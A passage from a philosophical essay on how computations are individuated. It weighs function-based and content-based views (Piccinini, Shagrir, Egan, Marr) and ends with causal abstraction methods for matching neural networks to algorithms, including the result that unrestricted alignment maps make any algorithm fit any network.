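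One answer is that P computes the three-valued function, since the arm uses all three outputs. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* attributes to Piccinini the view that computing systems usually perform their *maximal task*, the one that uses every input and output they can distinguish. Building a three-level gate for a two-level job would be wasteful. The paper objects that engineers sometimes build parts that can do more than a given job requires, such as a processor's arithmetic unit, and that natural selection doesn't always produce the most economical design. So the maximal task is not always the right one, though it may well be for an arm with three useful movements.

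Content seems to face the same difficulty as movement. Suppose low stands for apples, medium for mandarins and high for oranges. If it matters only that mandarins and oranges are both citrus fruit, P computes OR. If the difference between them matters, the three voltages have three different contents, and we have no reason to choose either AND or OR. Shagrir could say that P then computes the three-valued function, but Piccinini can say the same about the arm. So content determines a grouping only if something has already determined which differences in content matter. Fresco and colleagues make the related point that appeals to content presuppose a theory of representation, and that it is hard to say what representation is.

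Shagrir also describes a case in which function and content favour different groupings. Low stands for apples, and medium and high both stand for oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We need the OR reading to explain how the device tells apples from oranges, but the arm's movements favour the AND reading. Shagrir thinks we should go by content here, because scientists expect computational theories to explain tasks such as detecting edges or working out an object's shape from its shading. Piccinini accepts that computational explanations sometimes explain such tasks, so he can't reply that they explain only movements.

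This example shows that content can matter to which explanation we want. But Shagrir grants that AND might explain the arm's movements, so it seems natural to say that P computes OR as part of a fruit sorter and AND as part of an arm controller. It is less clear why OR should be *the* computation P performs. We might also wonder why the medium voltage stands for oranges when the arm responds to it just as it does to the voltage for apples. Shagrir suggests that the device may never have produced a medium output but would have if it had met certain oranges. That might give the medium voltage its content if content depends on what causes a state, but not if it depends on how the rest of the system uses the state.

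Shagrir argues that if grouping the voltages by function always gave the same result as grouping them by content, the functions would amount to a naturalistic account of content, and the semantic view would still be right. This doesn't seem to follow, because two properties can always occur together without being the same property. If Piccinini could group the voltages correctly by their functions in every case, he would not need to add that these functions are a kind of content.

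### Food, crowding and distant effects

A device's neighbours may not settle what it computes, because the same question can arise about them. Fresco and colleagues notice this problem in their discussion of the locust neuron. One part of the neuron compresses the signals roughly as a logarithm would before they meet, and another part applies roughly the reverse operation afterwards. This is good evidence that the process in between serves to multiply, even though we could also describe it as addition. But if it is unclear what the neighbouring parts compute, we can say what the process computes only relative to some description of them. This difficulty doesn't arise if the neighbouring parts don't compute, or if what they compute has only one reading.

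*Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* deals with such cases by considering more distant effects. It distinguishes *narrow* individuation, which depends only on what is inside the system, from *wide* individuation, which also depends on the system's surroundings. It also describes functions as more *proximal* or more *distal* according to how far along a chain of effects they lie. For example, a heart expands and contracts, which moves blood, which carries oxygen to the body's cells. The paper recommends looking inside the system first, then at its nearest effects outside, and going further only if this doesn't settle which computation the system performs. Piccinini's account is wide, but it stops at the receptors and muscles. Fresco and Shagrir both use the term *long-arm* for functions that extend into the environment.

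The paper's main example is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. The animal drifts if neither receptor detects light, swims upwards if both detect bright light, and swims sideways otherwise. This behaviour matches P's table, with no light, dim light and bright light as the inputs, and drifting, swimming sideways and swimming upwards as the outputs.

Suppose the plankton swims upwards to find food near the surface. Neither swimming sideways nor drifting gets it to the food, so we can group them together, and the plankton's visual system computes AND. In other circumstances, it might move to get away from other plankton that compete for the same food. Swimming sideways or upwards achieves this, so we can group those two together, and the system computes OR. The paper says only that natural selection favoured the movements because of these effects, not that any of the animal's states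 stand for food or for competitors.

Shagrir thinks nobody has shown that long-arm functions settle every case, though he doesn't deny that they might. He suspects that we can always group the effects differently. If a long movement of the robot arm reaches an apple and a moderate one doesn't, the moderate movement might still reach small apples. Similarly, the plankton might find a little food by swimming sideways.

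The paper gives a better answer here than Piccinini gave for the arm. Not every useful effect is a function. If swimming sideways occasionally brought in some food but made no difference to survival, it would not be *for* finding food. Whether it made a difference is a fact about the plankton's history, so we can't regroup the movements as we like. But natural selection can favour getting some food over none and a lot of food over some. In that case the history supports three groups, and the function is three-valued again.

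The plankton might contain two further mechanisms that use the visual system's output. One responds only to the signal for swimming upwards, while the other also responds to the signal for swimming sideways. According to the paper, if evolution shaped both to do this, the visual system computes AND for the first and OR for the second. It may even compute both at once. We then don't need to find a single right answer, and we may not need to look outside the animal.

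This account has surprising consequences. If some of the plankton move somewhere the rest of the animal no longer uses the visual system's output, then according to the paper the visual system no longer computes, even though it works exactly as before. If a mechanism that can use the OR reading appears in a plankton by chance, the visual system doesn't yet have the function of computing OR, because the new mechanism has no history of contributing to the animal's success. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* accepts both results and holds that nothing actually computes outside a functional context. Anyone who thinks that how a circuit works now determines what it computes will find this hard to believe.

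The account also works only if traits have distal functions. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, argues that a trait's function is only its most proximal effect. If he is right, finding food isn't a function of the plankton's visual system, and we can't use it to choose between AND and OR. The paper replies that biologists regularly ascribe functions at several distances. For example, they count both releasing insulin and regulating blood sugar as functions of the pancreas.

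A defender of the semantic view might think that functions like finding food are already a kind of content. *Teleosemantic* theories explain what a state represents partly by its biological function. But the paper points out that most of these theories require more than a function, since hearts and wings have functions and don't represent anything. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires an animal to be able to track the same thing by several different cues. A plankton that responds only to light doesn't track food in this way, so on his theory its states would not represent food, and its visual system could compute AND without content. On a less demanding theory, the same states might represent food. The plankton would then no longer be a clear case of a computation fixed without content, although the paper could still explain the grouping by what the movements are for.

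## One circuit in an eye or in an ear

Whether the plankton's visual system computes without content depends partly on which theory of content we accept. In 1991 the philosopher Martin Davies described a case that avoids this complication. One component, the *visex*, belongs to a visual system and works out how far away things are. Another, the *audex*, is physically identical but belongs to the auditory system of an imaginary creature and works out certain properties of sounds. The main parties to the dispute agree about what the components' states represent and disagree only about whether the two components perform the same computation.

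The visex works from *binocular disparity*. Our eyes are a few centimetres apart, so an object casts its image at slightly different places on the two retinas, and the size of the difference depends on the object's distance. The audex can work from anything, as long as its input signals take the same physical form as the visex's.

Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, imagines swapping the two components. Both creatures would behave as before, and their internal processes would not change. She concludes that the visex and the audex are computationally identical. Davies concludes that they are not, because a theory of the visex generalises about parts of visual systems, while a theory of the audex generalises about parts of auditory systems.

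The switch can't show which of them is right, because Davies can also expect a transplanted audex to work perfectly well. It would then compute depth from disparity like any other visex. We need to look at how perception scientists describe what such components do.

### Marr's edge detector

Much of the dispute has concerned a real theory, which the vision scientist David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). One part of it explains how we find edges. Suppose light falls on six neighbouring points of the retina with intensities 10, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50. We can find the edge in three steps:

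1. Subtract each number from the next one. This gives 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, so the light increases fastest in the middle.
2. Do the same with the new numbers. This gives 10, 10, −10, −10.
3. Find where the sign changes. It changes halfway along, between the points with intensities 20 and 40, which is where the light increases fastest.

Marr calls this change of sign a *zero-crossing*. Real images have two dimensions and a lot of irrelevant speckle, so his formula for the first two steps is

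∇²*G* ∗ *I*(*x*, *y*).

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the intensity at each point of the image. *G* is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and the asterisk stands for *convolution*, which here replaces each intensity with a weighted average of those around it. This blurs the image and removes the speckle. The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian, which extends our second round of subtraction to two dimensions. According to Marr's theory, cells in the retina and at the next stage of the visual pathway apply this filter, and cells in the visual cortex pick out the zero-crossings.

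None of this mentions objects, but the zero-crossings are useful because light usually changes sharply at an object's boundary. Shagrir thinks Marr wanted a computational theory to include both what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds. Adding suits a shop because buying nothing costs nothing, a refund cancels a purchase, and the total stays the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for separately. If the register multiplied, one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

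Everyone accepts that facts about shops and object boundaries explain why these computations are useful. The question is whether such facts also help determine what the computations are.

### Burge and Peacocke

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that theories of vision identify visual states partly by the perceiver's environment. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, reconstructs his argument from two premises. The first is that theories of vision identify visual states by what those states represent. The second is that what a visual state represents depends on the objects and properties in the world that normally cause it.

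Burge's main evidence is Marr's explanation of vision, including how we see depth. To measure disparity, the visual system has to work out which point in the left eye's image matches which point in the right eye's, and there are many possible false matches. Marr solves this problem by assuming that disparity changes smoothly across most of the image. This is usually true because matter holds together in objects with fairly smooth surfaces.

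Burge then asks us to imagine a world where this is no longer so. In Shagrir's version, the world is spiky and has different optical laws, which happen to produce the same patterns in the eyes and nervous system as our world does. The neurons would do exactly what they do now, but Burge concludes that they would perform a different computation because their states would represent different things.

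Christopher Peacocke also defends the appeal to content. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* lists him with Burge and Davies among the philosophers who think that psychological explanations identify states partly by the subject's environment. He holds that some computations essentially involve content, which is compatible with a computer alphabetizing meaningless strings. His view is attractive for perception, because an explanation of why someone sees a wall as three metres away seems to stop too early if it ends with a neuron in state 1.

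However, the psychologist may simply need to add the further fact that this state represents a distance of three metres. Scientists would support Burge or Peacocke if they used the same formula and the same grouping of states for two systems, yet insisted that the systems compute different things because their subject matter differs. They don't usually seem to do this. Neuroscientists say that a system that tracks where the eyes are pointing and a system that tracks how far an animal has walked from home both compute integration, and they apparently don't treat these as two kinds of integration.

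### Egan's gloss

Egan agrees with Burge that what a visual state represents depends on the environment, but she denies that what it represents determines which computational state it is. On her view, a visex state that represents depth could have represented sound, and an audex state that represents sound could have represented depth, without being a different computational state.

Egan's argument starts with what she calls a *realization function*, which groups physical states into symbols. If two systems are physically identical, any grouping available for one is also available for the other, so nothing could justify assigning a symbol to a state of the visex but not to the same state of the audex. She writes that "if two systems are molecular duplicates then they are computational duplicates."

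She finds the same view in Marr, who calls his formula "a precise specification of what the retina does". He uses words such as "edge" and "bar" for the symbols that early vision produces. But he warns that individual symbols do not reliably match the boundaries of objects, and the processes that use them respond to their position, length, width and orientation.

Egan can accommodate Marr's assumptions about the world. Her example comes from Shimon Ullman, who proved that three views of four points are enough to determine their arrangement in space, provided that the points belong to a rigid body and do not all lie in one plane. A mechanism that exploits this will usually recover the right shape in our world, where most things are rigid. In a world where most things changed shape as they moved, it would get shapes wrong, but Egan would say it was the same mechanism.

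In 1992 Egan compared the role of content to that of the models physicists use to make an unfamiliar theory easier to grasp. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, pictured Michael Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, although nobody took the picture literally. Similarly, describing the zero-crossings as edges helps us to follow the mathematics and to see that the theory answers our original question about vision. Other interpretations would fit too, and Egan says it wouldn't matter if we could also read a visual system as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets.

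Egan later called such interpretations glosses. According to Shagrir's commentary, her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, is realist about the vehicles of computation, which Egan calls "as real as written texts, maps and so on", but anti-realist about their non-mathematical content. She seems to have changed her mind about mathematical content, since in 1992 she treated even the pairing of an adder's states with numbers as an interpretation outside the theory.

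Shagrir tests the exception with a robot arm that has a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. A gate receives a signal from both sensors and gives a high output if at least one input is high. If high voltage represents pressure, a high output represents pressure on at least one side, and the gate computes OR. A second arm has a copy of the gate, wired so that low voltage represents pressure. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so a low output represents pressure on both sides, and the gate computes AND. Shagrir thinks we would explain the first arm's movement by saying that its gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that its gate computes AND.

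Egan dismisses deviant interpretations because, she says, they explain nothing, but here each interpretation explains a movement. If her theory distinguishes OR from AND, something besides the gate must determine which one the gate computes. The obvious candidate is the specific content, here pressure, which she calls a gloss. If her theory does not distinguish them, mathematical content seems no more a part of the theory than pressure is.

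Her best reply may be to return to her 1992 position and say that the theory specifies only which symbols lead to which, and that "OR", "AND" and the names of numbers belong to the interpretation. This would protect her claim that computation doesn't depend on content. But she would have to give up or greatly weaken the book's claim that computational theories specify which mathematical function a system computes. She would also still need to explain how we group voltages into symbols.

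### Different groupings in the eye and the ear

Davies and Egan both assume that the states of the visex and the audex fall into the same groups. Shagrir thinks the groupings could differ. Suppose both contain a neural version of the gate with three voltage levels, with boundaries at 2.5 and 5 millivolts.

In the visex, signals below 5 correspond to one intensity of light and signals above 5 to another. The audex does the same for sound, but with the threshold at 2.5. If the inputs are 7 and 1, the gate might output 4. In the visex, this means that 1 and 0 produce 0, so the gate works as an AND gate. In the audex, the same inputs produce 1, so it works as an OR gate.

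Egan's argument about physical duplicates doesn't exclude this. She is right that both groupings are available for both components, but it doesn't follow that a theory of vision and a theory of hearing must use the same one. To exclude it, she needs the further claim that a computation includes everything a component's physical structure allows.

Shagrir argues that cognitive science could not work that way, for much the same reason he gave about the batch of sensors. If a neuron in Mary's visex has three stable levels and the corresponding neuron in Paul's has only two, a vision scientist would still give both neurons the same computational description, because otherwise she might have nothing general to say about human vision.

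When the groupings are the same, Shagrir sides with Egan against Davies and Burge, because the difference between light and sound then matters no more than the difference between the calculator's numbers and fruit. Egan asked him in correspondence why facts about which things belong to the same class should count as content. He replied that they are facts about the things represented, and that even if we refuse to call them content, changing what some of the signals stand for can change them.

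This reply seems fair, but it leaves content with a modest role. A mechanist can also group the signals by their effects on later stages of vision, as with the robot arm. If those stages respond differently to 4 millivolts than to 1, it would be odd for a theory of vision to leave out the difference.

Shagrir's pair of components is imaginary, and a real pair would be better evidence. We would need a case in which neuroscientists already knew how some cells respond at every voltage, then regrouped the voltages only because they learned what the cells represent.

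Shagrir's interpretation of Marr is meant to supply something close to this. Marr thought we should study the problem that vision solves before we study neurons, just as we can't understand flight by looking only at feathers. Shagrir thinks this is because neurons implement too many algorithms at once, so we need facts about the world to know which one matters. But Marr's advice would be just as good if the neurons implemented a single algorithm that was very hard to recognise. The advice therefore does not show that the world helps determine what the visual system computes.

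### The eye-position integrator

Shagrir also offers a positive account of computing, on which a computing system *models* something. His main example is the *neural integrator*, a group of neurons in the brainstem. When we turn our heads, our eyes turn the other way so that the scene stays still on the retina. Organs behind the ears detect how fast the head is moving, which is enough to set the speed of the eyes. But to hold the eyes in their new place, the muscles also need a position signal, which the integrator produces from the velocity signal.

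Suppose the eyes point 5 degrees to the right and the integrator receives a signal for 10 degrees a second to the right, which lasts for 0.2 seconds. The stored position should move by 2 degrees:

5 + (10 × 0.2) = 7.

If the speed varies, the integrator has to integrate it, which means adding up the distances covered in each short stretch of time. For example, moving for 0.1 seconds at 10 degrees a second and then 0.1 seconds at 20 degrees a second covers 1 + 2 = 3 degrees.

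We can describe the same process without mentioning eyes. Suppose the input cells fire 2 extra spikes a second for each degree per second of velocity, and the output cells fire 3 extra spikes a second for each degree of position. The input signal is then 20 extra spikes a second for 0.2 seconds, or 4 extra spikes in all. The output rises by 6 spikes a second, from 15 to 21, and stays there. In general, the output rises by 1.5 times the total number of extra input spikes.

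So two things stand in the relation of integration. The eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, and the rise in the output is, apart from a constant factor, the integral of the input. When a system's inputs and outputs are related in the same way as things in the world, Shagrir says that the system *mirrors* that relation. On Shagrir's account, a physical system computes if and only if it meets three conditions:

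1. Its input-output behaviour mirrors a relation in some target, such as the eyes.
2. It implements a formal structure whose input-output function is the very function that the system and the target share.
3. Its inputs and outputs represent the things that stand in that relation.

A film projector may show pictures of events that follow one another in a regular way, but it doesn't compute, because what it does doesn't depend on how the events are related. It would run through the frames the same way if we cut up the film and rearranged it.

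The account also answers Marr's question about why a system computes one thing and not another. If the integrator squared the velocity before adding it up, our signal would give 10² × 0.2 = 20, and the eyes would overshoot by 18 degrees. Egan can say that the integrator computes integration, but Shagrir thinks this doesn't explain why a signal about velocity should turn into a signal about position. To explain that, we have to add that position is the integral of velocity.

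Shagrir finds evidence for this view in how neuroscientists discovered the integrator. David Robinson reported in 1968 that some cells fire in proportion to the velocity of the head and others in proportion to the position of the eye. He inferred that something between them must integrate. Researchers who study how animals find their way home without landmarks reason similarly. If the inner ear detects acceleration and the animal ends up knowing its position, they conclude that its nervous system must integrate twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position.

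These inferences probably do not need an unstated assumption that the brain mirrors the world, although Shagrir says they do. If one group of cells fires in proportion to velocity and another in proportion to position, the second rate has to be the integral of the first, apart from a constant. The mirroring follows from the two measurements and the fact that position is the integral of velocity. Egan could therefore accept everything Robinson inferred, and treat the match between firing rates and eye movements as the evidence from which Robinson worked out the computation.

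It is also unclear whether a system stops computing when it stops mirroring anything. Shagrir considers a world where position is not the integral of velocity, and he says that the network there would no longer represent the eye's position "when computing integration". But his definition requires a computing system to mirror a relation in what it represents, so the network could not be computing integration as a model of the eyes in that world. He could say that it merely implements integration, which is roughly what Egan means by computing it.

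Even a healthy integrator isn't a perfect model. When people try to hold their gaze in the dark, their eyes slowly drift, usually by less than one degree a second. Shagrir presumably has to allow approximate mirroring, or say that the brain is supposed to mirror the eyes even when it fails.

On this account, the visex and the audex perform the same computation if the relation between disparity and depth has the same mathematical form as the relation between the sounds that the audex deals with. They perform different computations if one relation matches the AND grouping and the other matches the OR grouping.

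### Explaining representation by computation

Shagrir has to say what a state represents without first saying what the system computes, to avoid the circularity Dewhurst warned about. He accepts that his view rules out theories on which a state's content is its computational role inside the system, but he can still appeal to how the state is connected to distant objects.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes the opposite order in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*. He would first identify a system's computation by its teleological function, without mentioning content, and then use the computation to help explain what the system represents. He replaces Fodor's slogan with Marcin Miłkowski's, "there is no representation without computation".

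His reason is that existing theories of representation have trouble on their own. Some explain content by biological function. A toad shoots out its tongue when certain cells respond to a small, dark, moving spot, and evolution favoured these cells because such spots are usually edible insects. The toad's evolutionary success fits the cells representing an insect, food or a dark spot. Other theories explain content by shared structure, in the way that distances on a map correspond to distances in a city. But structures are easy to match, so these theories let almost anything represent almost anything else.

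Putting computation first could help with the toad, because its computation is in one respect easier to identify than what its cells represent. The three answers disagree about what the cells represent, but they all distinguish firing from not firing. A function can therefore be too coarse to determine the cells' content and still be precise enough to determine how their states are grouped.

The computation could also limit the structures that we compare. Once we know that the neural integrator has the function of integrating firing rates, we can ignore the many other patterns in the same cells, such as changes in temperature. However, many things are related by integration. If a bath fills at 10 litres a minute for 0.2 minutes, it gains 2 litres, and the integrator matches the bath as well as it matches the eyes. So the computation narrows down what the cells could represent, but to determine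 what they do represent, we also need to know that the integrator is connected to eye muscles.

Coelho Mollo would presumably say that the visex and the audex perform the same computation and represent different things because their surroundings differ. We could support his order of explanation with cases in which scientists identify a computation first and work out its content later.

A 1988 study comes fairly close to identifying a computation without appeal to content. David Zipser and Richard Andersen modelled a region of the monkey brain where, in earlier recordings, 15 per cent of the cells responded only to the direction of the eyes, 21 per cent only to where an image fell on the retina, and 57 per cent to both. They trained an artificial neural network to combine the two kinds of information. The units in its middle layer came to behave much like the cells in the largest group, roughly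 multiplying one signal by the other. The network revealed this multiplication, and only later analysis revealed the parallel with relations outside the brain. But Zipser and Andersen had trained the network to give an object's position relative to the head. They chose this goal because of what they thought the brain represents, so content guided the search from the beginning.

### More than one kind of sorting

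Perhaps the visex and the audex perform the same computation by the standards of one science and different computations by the standards of another. Jonny Lee proposed this kind of pluralism in 2021, according to which there is no single correct way to individuate computations. Michael Rescorla's view also fits this approach, since he holds that content matters to theories of perception but not to a Turing machine that processes meaningless digits. Shagrir has some sympathy for pluralism, but he adds that we can still reject a notion of computation that is incoherent or that applies only in a very narrow area.

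Different scientists could need different answers. An engineer who wants to replace a damaged visex with a silicon chip has to know how the visex responds to every voltage, and she could use the same design for an audex. A psychologist who wants to know why Mary misjudges distances would probably ignore voltage differences that don't affect what Mary sees.

Marr noticed that other filters would also find edges, and he preferred the Laplacian partly because it takes less computation. We have to mention edges to explain why any of these filters is suitable, but we can explain the choice among the suitable filters by how much computation each one takes.

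Pluralism doesn't tell the psychologist which grouping of voltages to use, so the dispute between function and content can start again within her science. Finding that engineers and psychologists describe the same cells differently wouldn't be enough to support pluralism, because they might be describing different facts about a single computation, as two people might describe the same journey by its length and by its cost. The case for pluralism would be stronger if each description were useful in its own science and we couldn't derive both from one fuller account of what the cells compute.

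## A network that compares two pairs and the algorithms it implements

Neuroscientists cannot yet record how a cell responds at every voltage, so we can only guess whether they would still have to choose between groupings if they had those recordings. By contrast, researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider what we would still have to explain if we had the same access to brains. Their main example is a network that compares two pairs of objects.

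The task is to say whether two pairs of objects agree. They agree if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Two triangles agree with two squares, and a triangle and a square agree with a circle and a star, but two triangles do not agree with a circle and a star. Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s to study abstract thought, because it requires comparing relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons and other primates have not succeeded. Some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn to do it for objects that were not used in training. Geiger and colleagues report that they can, provided that each object enters the network as a pattern across several input units.

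The obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second pair, and then checks whether the results match. A network that gives the right answers might use this algorithm or another.

### Matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues describe both networks and algorithms as *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The obvious algorithm, which we can call the *comparison circuit*, has seven variables. A1 to A4 are the objects, each of which is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they are not. B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 if they are not. If the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0, which means that the pairs do not agree.

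An *intervention* changes a variable's mechanism. The simplest kind holds the variable at a constant value, so it no longer depends on anything else. If we hold B2 at 1 while the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), C becomes 1. In an *interchange intervention*, the constant is the variable's value in another run. For example, we give the circuit a second input, record B2's value, and hold B2 at that value in the original run.

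Now let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and let H be a simpler one, such as the comparison circuit. To compare them, we need a map τ from the values of L's variables to the values of H's variables, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The models match if

τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*ω*₍*ᵢ*₎)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where "Run" stands for the values that the variables end up with. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and then translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the circuit, and we get the same thing either way.

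H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if we can make this match by assigning each of H's variables its own separate set of variables in L. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proves that we can get any such H from L by leaving out some of L's variables, merging others into clusters, and grouping the values of each cluster. The last operation is the same grouping that caused trouble for Shagrir's gates, applied to activations instead of voltages.

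A warming rock would not pass this test, since the test covers what would happen under interventions and requires separate parts for separate variables.

### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that passes. They chose its weights themselves. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. The fixed function in each unit is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The units in the first hidden layer are

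h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)  
h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is positive. The next layer combines the results:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)  
k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)  
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)  
k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4).

The output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4).

An output of 0 counts as C = 1, which means the pairs agree, and a positive output counts as C = 0.

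The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99. This cannot be right, because if both pairs differed the output would be 1.98, which would mean that they do not agree. With −0.99 the network gives the right answer for all sixteen inputs, so the minus signs have presumably dropped out. (For inputs of 0 and 1 we could leave out k3 and k4 altogether. They matter when objects can differ by different amounts. With the input (0, 3, 0, 1), for example, both pairs differ but k1 is 2, and k3 and k4 bring the output back down to 0.)

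To show that the comparison circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network, we let h1 and h2 together correspond to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. Each B counts as 1 if its two units are equal and as 0 if they are not. We leave out the second hidden layer. The table shows two ordinary runs and two interchange interventions:

| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
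|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), with h3 and h4 from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), with h1 and h2 from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, we put the values for a matching second pair into a run where the second pair differs. According to the circuit, the answer should change from 0 to 1, because B1 and B2 are now both 1, and it does. In the fourth row, we put in the values for a differing first pair. Both pairs now count as different, so the answer is again 1.

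When the first pair differs, h1 and h2 can be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and our map treats these as the same state. We can justify this grouping without saying what the units stand for, because the next layer receives only their sum, which is 1 in both cases. *Causal Abstraction* makes a similar point with a philosopher's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

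The match between the network and the algorithm fails if we force h1 and h2 both to be 1. Under the map, equal values mean that the first pair matches, but the next layer receives a sum of 2 and responds as if the pair were different. No input produces this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore count only interventions that use values the network could reach on some input.

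### A match after a rotation

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. It tends to spread information over overlapping sets of units, so that no set corresponds to just one variable of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* shows how this can happen in a model that computes AND. The model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

u1 = x1 cos 20° + x2 sin 20°  
u2 = x2 cos 20° − x1 sin 20°.

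If we plot the inputs as a point, the hidden units give that point's coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The output mechanism undoes the tilt and returns 1 if the two recovered numbers add up to 2.

The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of about (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives about (1.28, 0.60). Suppose we want to change x1 from 0 to 1 by an interchange intervention on the hidden layer. If we copy u1 from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run, we get (1.28, 0.94). The recovered numbers then add up to 2.20, so the output is 0, although AND should return 1. We have to undo the tilt before the swap, which turns the hidden values back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). We then copy the first number across to get (1, 1) and restore the tilt to get (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1.

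A *translation* is any one-to-one map of this kind from the values of a model's variables to those of a new set of variables. It loses no information, so it describes the same system in different terms. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable translation of the system. They call this *abstraction under translation* and leave open which class of translations is suitable.

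Researchers look for a translation by a method called *distributed alignment search*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Decide how many of the new coordinates each variable in the algorithm will have.
2. Start with an arbitrary alignment map and use it to make interchange interventions on the network.
3. Compare the network's output with the output that the algorithm gives after the corresponding intervention.
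4. Adjust the map to reduce the error, without changing the network's weights, and repeat.
5. Test the finished map on interventions that the search did not use.

The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For example, the hand-built network with the misprinted weights gives the wrong output only when both comparisons come out as "different". If we choose inputs of 0 and 1 at random, this happens in a quarter of the interventions, so the network scores 75 per cent.

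When Geiger and his collaborators applied these methods to a network that had learned to compare pairs, they could not match the comparison circuit to sets of units, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. This seems to be good evidence that the network compares each pair and then compares the results, because a rotation only turns the axes and could hardly have done the comparing itself.

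### A circuit with the answer too early

More complicated translations can do more. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit with the same inputs and outputs, which we can call the *shortcut circuit*. Its variable D1 is 1 if the first pair matches. D2 computes from all four inputs whether the pairs agree, and C copies D2. No variable separately computes whether the second pair matches.

Still, if we know whether the first pair matches and whether the pairs agree, we can work out whether the second pair matches. It does if D1 and D2 are equal. So we can translate the shortcut circuit into the comparison circuit by letting B1 be D1 and B2 be 1 when D1 equals D2. This translation is one-to-one. To hold B1 at 1, we have to hold D1 at 1 and also give D2 a new mechanism that depends only on the second pair.

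So if we allow every translation, the shortcut circuit implements the comparison circuit. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that it doesn't.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If we put no restriction on alignment maps, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

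1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
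5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The third assumption can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption when their weights are still random.

A network that solves the pair-comparison task and keeps all sixteen inputs distinct illustrates how the proof works. We number the inputs by reading their digits in binary, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7. We then choose an alignment map that translates a hidden layer into three coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and one spare. For input 13, all three coordinates are 13.

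To read B1, we look up input 13 in a table and see that its first pair matches, so B1 is 1. We read B2 in the same way and find that it is 0. We then copy B2's coordinate from the run with input 7, which gives (13, 7, 13). The second pair of input 7 matches, so B2 is now 1, and the comparison circuit would output 1. No ordinary run produces (13, 7, 13), so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We pick activations that make the rest of the network output 1, which the third assumption guarantees exist.

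We can do the same for every other combination. We never run out of activations, even with an endless list of inputs, because the ones that lead to a given answer fill a continuous range, which contains more points than any list. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare coordinate to carry information forward.

In this example, the algorithm comes from the table rather than from the network. We could have used the same table for the shortcut circuit or for any other algorithm that gives the same answers. The network only had to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce either answer.

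The hand-built network does not meet the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is the same for (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), because it depends only on the difference within each pair. So if an algorithm copies the first object for later use, the copy cannot be recovered from that layer by any map, however complicated. The theorem depends on networks keeping more information than the task requires, which real networks apparently do.

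Chalmers could object to the contrived matches on the grounds that each variable of an algorithm needs its own physical region, and a coordinate in Sutter and colleagues' map is not a region. But this requirement would also rule out the match between the comparison circuit and the trained network, because the axes of a rotated space are not regions either.

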